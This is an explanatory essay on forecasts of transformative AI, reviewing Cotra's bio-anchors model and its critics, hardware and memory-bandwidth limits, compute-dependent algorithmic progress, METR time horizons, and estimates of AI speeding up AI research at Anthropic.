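Karnofsky estimates in *Forecasting transformative AI* that in 2021, training a network ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months would have cost around a million trillion dollars. Even with a budget of a trillion dollars, cheaper computing and better algorithms would have to increase the training each dollar buys by a factor of a million, or 20 doublings.

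### Cutting the hardware gains

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounted mostly to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. To show this, he varied how much cheaper computing could become and recorded the chance of TAI by 2100. Each factor in the table is 144, the total improvement Cotra could foresee from conventional hardware, multiplied by whatever further progress is assumed.

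| Total fall in the price of computing | Orders of magnitude | Chance of TAI by 2100 | Points gained per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% | |
| 144 × 6 | 2.9 | 52% | 6 |
| 144 × 600 | 4.9 | 66% | 7 |
| 144 × 60,000 | 6.9 | 78% | 6 |

The last row allows for a bigger fall than the factor of a million in Epoch AI's summary, perhaps because the two have different starting points.

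The engineer Dan Luu cited these results as evidence that the model was "at best, highly flawed". But Luu had taken 34 percent to be the result after a 144-fold improvement, when it was the result after no improvement. That reading implies that making computing six times cheaper would raise the chance by 18 points and making it another 10,000 times cheaper would raise it by only 26 more, which no sensible model of this kind would predict.

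A commenter who disclosed being married to Cotra explained the mistake. The first 18 points come from almost three orders of magnitude and the other 26 from four more, so the gains are roughly proportional. This matches the table, where each order of magnitude adds six or seven points.

Luu corrected the post and called the error "fairly major", but kept the conclusion. Luu still objected that someone without deep knowledge of semiconductors had guessed the ceiling on hardware progress, so the probability calculated from it was also a guess, however precise it looked. Luu also found the model's results at the extremes implausible, thinking 34 percent too high if computers never improved and 88 percent too low if computing were unlimited and free. The 88 percent figure is low mainly because Cotra had reserved 10 percent for requirements beyond all six estimates.

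The commenter replied that the ceiling was not arbitrary, because physics sets an upper bound on it and ordinary extrapolation sets a lower one. But Ho and colleagues' energy limit gives some support to Luu. At 2023 electricity prices, it leaves room for about 11 more doublings of computing per dollar, or 3.4 orders of magnitude, which is about half of what Cotra assumed. Interpolating between the rows of the table, this lower ceiling would reduce the chance of TAI by 2100 from 78 percent to about 55 percent.

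However, a lower ceiling hardly affects the nearer dates. If prices halve every 2.5 years, they take until about 2049 to fall by a factor of 864, the ceiling in the table's second row. The model's probability of TAI by then is already nearly 47 percent. Lowering the ceiling to that level removes most of the progress expected in the second half of the century but almost none before it. Only a break in the price trend soon after 2025, as in the first row, would change the forecast for the next twenty years.

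The rate at which the price of computation falls affects these forecasts sooner than the point where it stops falling. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* called the report's 2.5-year halving time too optimistic because the recent figure was closer to 3.5 years. Defenders pointed to a conservative version in Cotra's report that used 3.5 years and stopped the decline after four orders of magnitude, among other cautious assumptions. That version still gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100.

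The comment's stronger point was that Cotra had entered a single number for each trend. The final distribution therefore reflected uncertainty about the requirement but not about prices, spending or algorithms, and should have been much wider. Leaving out that uncertainty turned out to matter, in a direction few critics of the hardware forecast had worried about.

### How the forecast fared

Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviewed the forecast. He drew on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had updated a related model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. The table converts Cotra's assumptions and the growth rates Crox used into doublings per year.

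| Driver | Cotra's assumption after 2025 | Measured growth used by Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 0.4 | 0.4–0.7 (35 to 60 percent a year) |
| Spending on a training run | 0.5 | 1.3 (2.5-fold a year) |
| Algorithms | 0.3–0.5 | 1.6 (threefold a year) |
| All three | 1.2–1.4 | 3.3–3.6 |

Cotra's total implies that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's original model and about 12 for the measured growth. Astral Codex Ten puts the measured growth at a factor of 10.7 per year, from 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms 3.0 times as efficient. It also gives 3.6 as the total growth Cotra and Davidson had expected, but this looks like the measured growth in physical computation, given by mistake.

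Hardware has improved slightly faster than Cotra expected. Computing per dollar on AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years, so critics who argued for a longer doubling time have so far been wrong. But her starting estimate of computing per dollar was too low. In 2022 she noted that she had used an outdated chip, the V100, when its successor offered two to three times as much computing per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and they kept their chips busy about half the time instead of a third. Together these corrections make computing 6 to 14 times cheaper. At her rates of growth, that brings every date forward by two or three years. If hardware had been the only driver, it would have brought them forward by six to nine years.

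Alexander judged the spending forecast to be close as well, which is fair for the level in 2025. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion, and one estimate puts the training cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at $400 million. She assumed that spending would double every six months until 2025 and then grow more slowly. That slowdown has not happened, since the cost of training frontier models was still growing about 3.5-fold a year in late 2026.

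Algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, compared with the roughly 30 percent Cotra had assumed. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained leading programs released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The computation needed fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition, a narrow, well-defined problem, and nobody could yet do that for transformative AI.

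Most of the error came from the data, not from this adjustment. A halving time of 16 months is 0.75 doublings a year, which is still less than half of the measured 1.6. Alexander attributes the remaining gap to the choice of task. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on some tasks than on others, and that it is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, unlike advancing the frontier of AI. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

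The effect on the date is large. The example here is the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which has the most weight. Cotra priced a training run of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $1 million in 2020. On her price trend, $1 billion would buy about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. After five years of better algorithms, about 24 doublings would remain. The dates below use the sum-of-drivers formula, with spending limited to 1 percent of US GDP and no limit on algorithms.

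| Rates after 2025 | Hardware keeps improving | Hardware stops improving in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2044 | 2061 |
| Measured | 2032 | 2035 |

A full breakdown in hardware delays the forecast by 17 years at Cotra's rates, but by less than three at the measured rates. Much of the dependence on Moore's law that Nostalgebraist found therefore came from assuming that spending and algorithms grow slowly. The measured rates may not last, because at 2.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run reaches the spending limit in 2031.

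The often-quoted date of 2030 comes from Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model. The original model predicted AI capable of automating the whole economy in about 2040 (Alexander gives 2043). Using the measured growth rates moved this to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and used the model to work out how much further they had to go. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with the algorithms of 2022. Lowering the requirement alone gave 2032, and making both changes gave late 2028.

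Crox then considered slower and faster scenarios, which gave dates from 2026 to about 2035 and an average of 2030. The central scenario includes a partial breakdown, in which yearly growth in training computation falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold by 2030 because data centres would otherwise cost hundreds of billions of dollars each. The date still falls in 2027 or 2028, since most of the growth happens before the slowdown has much effect. In the conservative scenario, growth in training computation slows to 1.5-fold a year by the early 2030s, and algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year throughout.

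Astral Codex Ten presents 2030 as the date Davidson's model gives with the right growth rates, but those rates account for only about half of the change in the date. The other half depends on the 2.5 percent figure, which Crox admits is hard to support with data. As of December 2026, the fastest scenario, which has full automation by the end of that year, has almost certainly failed, but the others are still possible.

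Alexander also concludes that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much", because AI is on track to reach human level before the law breaks down. His reasoning holds only if the law refers to computing per dollar. When Cotra was writing, growth in transistor density had already slowed, and the cost of a transistor was falling far more slowly than before, if at all. Neither slowdown undermined her forecast, because she had extended the trend in the price of computing, which chip designers kept going by other means.

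People who took the end of Moore's law more seriously than Cotra made less accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions), to predict several of the quantities in Cotra's model. With the superforecasters' median predictions as inputs, the model gives TAI a 60 percent chance by 2100 instead of 78 percent. Hadshar found that some of the superforecasters' predictions for 2024 were already wrong in 2023, although they had two more years of data than Cotra.

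The participants' reasons included physical limits, the faltering of Moore's law and a belief that training costs had stalled at around $10 million. One team's median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI experiment of 2024 was only $25 million. Many participants also made the simpler mistake of taking hardware prices from an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

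### The scenario that put GPT-5 in 2040

Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), asked what would happen to AI if hardware stopped improving. The essay starts from the computation available for training a model:

computation = training time × number of processor cores × peak speed of each × utilization

Constantin assumed that training runs, which already took months, could not get much longer. In this forecast, transistors would also stop shrinking by about 2030, because heat would start to switch very small ones at random and lithography would reach its limits at about the same time. If chips then stopped getting faster, a jump in scale like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a factor of about 60 to 150, would take until the end of the decade.

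Limits on memory bandwidth led to a still slower scenario. Most of a model's parameters are stored in memory chips separate from the processor, which has to fetch them repeatedly during training. Over 20 years, peak processor speed had risen 90,000-fold, but memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver each second, had risen only 30-fold. At 60 percent utilization, moving data takes up about two and a half months of a six-month training run. Constantin calculated that if this time could at most double, computation could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. Constantin wrote that this world "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040."

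The limits are stricter than the assumption implies. A 30-fold rise in 20 years is 3.3-fold in seven years and 18-fold in 17, so the limits match the growth in bandwidth alone. Allowing the transfer time to double should have roughly doubled the limits. Even with that change, the scenario would have left AI with less than one more GPT-sized jump in 17 years.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A product name is a poor test because a company can give it to any model, but Constantin's limit on computation also proved too low. If training computation grows fivefold each year, as it has since 2020, it passes the limit for 2030 in eight months and the limit for 2040 in less than two years.

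The biggest omission was that money can buy bandwidth. Each AI processor comes with its own memory, so a company that buys ten times as many processors also gets ten times the total bandwidth. Constantin rejected this solution because more data means more updates to the model, and each update needs more trips to memory. But that is true only if the batch size (the number of examples a model processes between updates) stays fixed. Developers can use larger batches as they add processors, so that each parameter fetched from memory is used for more examples. Communication between the processors limits how far this can go, but it had not stopped the growth by 2026.

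Buyers could also pay for better memory. Constantin noted that stacked memory, which has many more connections to the processor, cost up to $120 a gigabyte, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. That price can be worth paying for an AI company whose expensive processors would otherwise sit idle, though it looks prohibitive if the aim is cheap computing.

Software can also reduce the number of trips to memory. Constantin described two methods: FlashAttention, which tripled the training speed of GPT-2, and another that made training a model of similar size eight times faster by not storing the same data on several processors. If those gains multiplied, training would be 24 times faster, a larger factor than all the growth in bandwidth expected by 2040. The gains probably overlap, and large models benefit less from FlashAttention, but because bandwidth grows slowly, a few one-time improvements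 can postpone the limit it sets by many years.

AI can also improve without a much larger training run. From 2024, developers got large gains by letting models do more computation while answering. Constantin expected progress to continue through better algorithms and specialised models after scaling stopped, so the essay was more accurate on this point than in its date for GPT-5.

The 2040 date was also conditional. Constantin wrote that if memory limits loosened by a factor of ten or more, the computation used for AI could grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2030. If the current trend of fivefold growth a year holds, computation will have grown by a factor of 1,000 between mid-2023 and late 2027, so even the top of that range was too cautious.

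## Forecasts in which algorithmic progress depends on computing power

The sum-of-drivers formula understates the delay from a hardware slowdown if algorithms also improve more slowly when researchers have less computing power for experiments.

In the earlier example of ten doublings from 2017, hardware and spending together added 0.75 doublings a year, and algorithms added 0.5. If algorithms instead improve by two thirds of a doubling for every doubling of computing power, the two versions give the same rate of progress until the hardware trend breaks.

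| Hardware after 2017 | Date if algorithms keep their pace | Date if algorithms slow with computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2 years | 2025 | 2025 |
| Doubles every 4 years | 2027 | 2029 |
| Stops improving | 2030 | 2041 |

If algorithmic progress depends on computing power, a full breakdown in transistor scaling delays the predicted date by 16 years instead of five, because algorithmic progress slows to a third of its old pace along with growth in computing power.

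### From computing power to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker in November 2025, forecasts AI time horizons assuming that algorithmic progress depends on computing power. The time horizon is a measure of AI ability developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, because it succeeds that often only on easier tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon of the best models doubled every seven months.

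The forecast starts from two equations. The first makes the time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is the computation used to train the model, A is the efficiency of its algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which economists use to describe how research produces ideas, gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the computing power spent on experiments. The constant λ measures how much more progress a lab gets from more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

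Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve too fast for the experiments behind them, the bottom of this fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. It settles where the two grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Now suppose a lab always divides its computing between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that C and E both grow at a rate g. Then

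growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ has been constant because time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates for years. They estimate it at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, better algorithms contribute almost as much as extra training computation, but both contributions shrink together when computing slows.

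Algorithmic progress takes time to adjust when growth in computing power changes. Half of the adjustment happens within months if computing power keeps growing as fast as it has recently, but takes longer if growth is slow. In the ten-doubling example, allowing for this lag with λ equal to 1 moves the predicted date under a full breakdown from 2041 to about 2038. If hardware and spending both stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but each doubling of their efficiency would take 2^β times as long as the one before.

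The same reasoning applies to AI. At recent growth rates, spending adds about 1.26 doublings of training computation a year, hardware adds 0.59, and better algorithms add another 1.6 doublings of effective compute. If hardware stopped improving but algorithms kept their pace, the wait for a given level of effective compute would be about 20% longer. If algorithmic progress also slowed in proportion to the growth in training computation, the wait would be almost 50% longer.

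### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come from computation. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training computation on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

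The relationship was roughly linear over about four orders of magnitude of computation. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation among 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of data, so they did not use their computation equally well. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9 percent.

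The test covers only two model families, and most of their time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. A curve that bends downwards fitted even better, with an R-squared of 0.972, which would mean that extra computation has diminishing returns. More fundamentally, the test compares models with the same algorithms, so it can't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when computing power grows more slowly. That part of the forecast depends entirely on the second equation.

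The historical record also doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depends on computing power. Computing power grew steadily throughout the period, so any other steady cause of algorithmic progress would have produced the same record. Nagy and colleagues had this problem when they tried to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, with a central estimate of 3.5-fold a year and a 95 percent confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

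### Why later milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues' main scenario uses OpenAI's projection of its computing budget up to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the final year's projected rate. In this scenario, computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

A one-week time horizon at 50 percent reliability then arrives about two years later than it otherwise would. A one-month horizon is delayed by four years at 50 percent reliability, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80 percent reliability.

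As in any partial breakdown, the delay is longer when the original date falls further after the start of the slowdown. The 80 percent horizon is always behind the 50 percent horizon, so it has more growth left when the slowdown starts and is delayed longer.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues used the downward-bending curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven, because each milestone then needed more computing power.

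All of this slowdown comes from spending. The scenario assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so a break in that trend would add to these delays.

### Replacing computing power with AI labour

Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of the second equation because they assumed that labs run short of computing power before they run short of people. The equation therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without new hardware.

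An appendix adds human researchers to the model, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Hiring makes little difference because staff numbers grow much more slowly than computing power.

AI labour could grow much faster than human labour. Suppose growth in computing power fell from fivefold a year to 2.2-fold, or half as many doublings a year. Using the appendix's values, research labour would have to grow about 8.4-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend. No company can hire that fast, but one might reach that rate by running more and better AI researchers.

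The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, extends METR's trend in time horizons but makes progress depend on computing power, human labour and automation. In the model, AI can help with coding, which lets a lab set up experiments faster, and with research taste, which means choosing good experiments and learning more from each one.

Better coding helps less and less as a lab runs out of computing power for its experiments. Better research taste gets more out of the same computing power, so it is the more promising substitute for hardware. Taste alone could sustain an acceleration only if it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This happens in 38 percent of the AI Futures Model's simulations, and each doubling of research speed then comes sooner than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than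 the one before if only taste improves.

The model allows for a software-only acceleration, but its forecasts still depend heavily on computing power. With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, an AI that can do all of a lab's coding arrives in 2030. If computing power for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the date is March 2031. The delay shrinks from about nine years to one because by 2029 the lab already has most of the computing power it needs.

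Another calculation with the model compares a lab whose computing power stays fixed with one that first loses 90 percent of its computing power. Progress in the second lab is about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because better software makes up for some of the missing hardware.

Later growth can make up for a one-time cut in computing power, but a permanently lower growth rate adds to the delay every year. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies should limit the share of their computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts at 64 percent, so the cap is roughly a fourfold cut. If computing power grows by about 180 percent a year, the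 figure in ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), the company makes up the loss in about 16 months.

Algorithmic progress also depends on computing power because some improvements help mainly large training runs. In a made-up example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the same change makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, labs would get no further benefit from such changes, even ones they had already discovered. Epoch AI suggests that a handful of these changes may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms. Davidson expects the effect on a software-only acceleration to be small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

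### Construction times

The projection for OpenAI assumed a slowdown in computing power. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI offers a reason to expect one: larger projects take longer to build. The time from planning an AI project to releasing the model depends on what the company has to buy or build first.

| What the company needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | under $30 million | almost none |
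| Its own processors | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to construction time. This slows growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather fund a tenfold increase and see how much the resulting models earn before deciding on the next one, so longer construction delays each decision.

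OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in about 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. The main estimate in its essay is that lead times rise by a year for each tenfold increase. Adding just those years would give about 2032, but in the essay the delays accumulate as the company grows. The size of the effect is very uncertain. Near its end, the essay discusses lead times rising by four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", not the year in its main estimate.

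Reaching $1 trillion in 2035 would mean that spending grows by an average of about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If computing per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, total computing power would grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, and time horizons would grow about 30 percent more slowly, according to Whitfill's equation. If hardware also stopped improving, time horizons would grow about 65 percent more slowly.

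Several measures could shorten the wait. Data centres typically take one to two years to build, but xAI built Colossus in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Investors might learn to judge a model's economic value from tests before its release. Epoch AI thought these measures would not prevent a slowdown, but expected that labs could keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two by taking computing power from other uses.

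### Spending and time horizons in 2026

The slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. Training computation was still growing about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI put the industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The forecast of a trillion-dollar cluster concerns a single company, so the industry total doesn't test it directly, but it suggests that chip supply might become a limit. The leading labs have been able to increase their computing faster than the world's supply of AI computing has grown because they use only part of it. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand the supply, and speeding up that expansion would be difficult with spending already near $1 trillion a year.

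Time horizons have grown faster than the old trend of one doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports METR's finding that the company's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the longest that METR's tasks can measure.

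A working month is about 167 hours, a little over three doublings beyond 16 hours. Those doublings would take two years at the old pace and one at the new, so the one-month milestone would come in 2027 or 2028. That is before or just as growth in computing power slows in the OpenAI scenario, so the slowdown would hardly delay the milestone.

The faster growth is also a problem for the strict form of Whitfill's result. Training computation grew about fivefold a year both before and after the change, but time horizons now double nearly twice as often, so something besides training computation must have changed.

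The two candidates are AI labour and the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability began rising faster at about the time these models arrived. Companies were also using more computation to answer each question and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In the AI Futures Model's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo expected this boost to fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the training budget.

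### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the most direct evidence on AI labour. Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

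Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80 percent.

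Ruling out training computation doesn't rule out computing power, because labs also need it for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

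labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress requires 3.5 times as much labour if only labour increases, but twice as much if experiment computing also doubles. If the acceleration came mostly from labour, it might continue after hardware scaling breaks down, but if it needed a matching increase in experiment computing, much of it would disappear.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast assumed slow progress in algorithms, takes METR's result as evidence of a very large increase in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

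1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and experiment computing matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. If most of that gain came within the past year, it slightly exceeds the 8.4-fold yearly growth in labour that would offset a halving in the growth of computing power. But labour would have to keep multiplying at that rate to maintain the offset. If the gain stayed at tenfold, progress would eventually depend on computing power again.

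METR's staff and collaborators have modelled the feedback in different ways. In a July 2026 piece listed in METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined whether AI's help with research could make the acceleration self-sustaining, a possibility that Whitfill's earlier forecast excluded. Thomas Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, from February 2026, projects that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

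The AI Futures Project's newer forecast is much earlier, with a median date of July 2027 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, according to ronbodkin. His own version of the model gives February 2029 because it assumes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a good experimental result will be useful in practice, a skill that is hard to measure and so hard to train. Both versions assume that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of how AI progresses. A hardware breakdown at the start of 2027 could affect only the last six months before the first date, but more than two years before the second.
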